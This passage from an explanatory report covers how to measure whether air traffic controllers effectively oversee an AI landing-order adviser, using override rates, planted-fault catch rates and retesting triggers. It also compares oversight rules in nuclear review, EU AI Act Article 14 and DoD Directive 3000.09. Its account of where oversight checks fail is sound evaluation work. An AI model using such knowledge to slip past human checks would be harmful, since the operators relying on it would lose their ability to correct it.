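| Results returned | Decisions whose outcome reached the person who made them, divided by all decisions | Controllers who never learn how their choices turned out |

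The second measure is the hardest to get because the rejected order is never used. The team can run both orders from the same starting traffic in its closed-loop simulator and ask reviewers to judge them without knowing which one the controller chose.

Every measure in the table except response time is a fraction, because a count of failures alone doesn't give a rate. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn that someone must also record the exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked. Ten bad proposals in a month are alarming if the adviser made 500 proposals, but much less so if it made 50,000. Failures can also come in clusters. One stormy afternoon might produce most of a month's bad proposals, so a month with few bad proposals doesn't prove that the adviser has improved.

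Managers are likely to look at the override rate first, and it is the easiest figure to misread. If controllers rarely reject a proposal, the adviser may be very good, or the controllers may have stopped checking. Consider two airports with the same override rate (illustrative, per 1,000 proposals):

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 9 | 16 |
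| Correct proposals overturned | 11 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides that were right | 45% | 80% |
| Wrong proposals that got through | 1 | 64 |

Airport B looks better when judged by the share of overrides that were right, although its controllers let 64 times as many errors through. They override only the most obvious mistakes, so their overrides are usually right. Nobody at either airport knows the figures in the first or last row, because nobody has found the errors that got through.

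Planting 60 faults would reveal the difference, because the controllers at Airport A would catch about 54 and those at Airport B about 12. The team can also use the catch rate to estimate the number of real errors. Airport B's controllers caught 16 real errors and 20% of the planted ones, which suggests that there were 16 / 0.2 = 80 real errors in all. This estimate is rough because, with 12 catches in 60, the true catch rate could be from about 11% to 32%, so the number of errors could be between 50 and about 150. It also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones.

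Some employers plant faults during real work. Software on airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, then show the screener a message saying it was a test. Planting a fake landing order is riskier. The display could show such a message when the controller enters her choice, before she radios the pilots, but the test would already have taken her attention away from real aircraft. If the message failed to appear, she would radio the fake order to the pilots. The airport should probably keep planted faults in the simulator.

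Controllers expect trouble in a simulator, so they may check proposals more carefully there. Comparing response times can help detect this. If a controller spends 25 seconds on each simulated proposal but accepts live ones in four seconds, her simulator score doesn't measure how she works on shift.

### When the evidence expires

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, the system's expected operating conditions, and evidence. They add that the evidence applies only to the configuration that produced it. When engineers change a model, prompt, tool or workflow, they should document the change and retest whatever it affects. Even an update that makes the adviser more accurate can invalidate the old results, because controllers who see fewer errors may check less.

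The airport doesn't have to repeat the whole trial after every change. A new colour on the display might need only a few sessions, while a new model needs the replay, the closed-loop simulation and a fresh set of planted faults. More arrivals per hour, a new group of controllers or drift in the traffic also warrant a retest, even if the software hasn't changed. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set in advance the criteria that will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. The adviser's safer mode could show arrival times without proposing an order.

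### What assessors demand

Outside assessors may also want to see this evidence, but they ask for different things. The table compares a safety review, a product law and a weapons policy.

| Assessor's rule | What it demands | Evidence that would help | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of function allocation | A documented reason for each allocation, making use of human strengths and avoiding human limitations | A record of each choice, and simulator trials with plant crews | How good the crew's performance has to be |
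| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People who can effectively oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it | Catch rates for planted faults, response times, and tests of the stop function | How often oversight has to work to count as effective |
| U.S. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Realistic tests with trained operators, including tests of time and area limits | Which level is appropriate, and at what stage |

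Nuclear reviewers look most closely at how designers reached their decision. They follow a model called NUREG-0711, whose current version dates from 2012. Function allocation is an early element, and later ones cover validating the whole control room with crews in a simulator and monitoring human performance once the plant is running. Applicants propose their own criteria for passing, which the reviewers then assess. A well-kept allocation record would help an applicant a lot, but a plant could have excellent records of an allocation that works badly, so the simulator results matter more.

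Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, interrupt the system's operation, and remain aware of automation bias. A provider might claim to have met the last requirement with a warning in the manual, although the evidence suggests that instructions don't prevent automation bias. A catch rate would be much stronger evidence, but Article 14 doesn't require one. The rules are more specific for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

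These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aviation, but EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. For a European version of the landing adviser, Article 14 would therefore apply only indirectly, through those rules.

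Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate" human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could exercise that judgement before launch, although the directive is often misread as requiring a person to approve every shot. The U.S. government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Other parts of the directive are easier to test. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of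 Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. The label depends on what the loop is defined to include. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The label also sets no minimum for what the person contributes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop by most definitions, but it couldn't properly check the classification it acted on.

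DiNapoli would replace the "loop" label with "meaningful human control" as the standard for targeting, and maintains that the department already applies this standard in a disjointed way. His criticism of the loop is convincing, but "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" until someone defines how to measure it, and a contractor who wants to pass a review will interpret either word in its own favor. A regulator could remove much of this vagueness by asking every applicant for the same three measurements: how much time the operator has, what share of planted faults she catches in that time, and how often her intervention stops the action.
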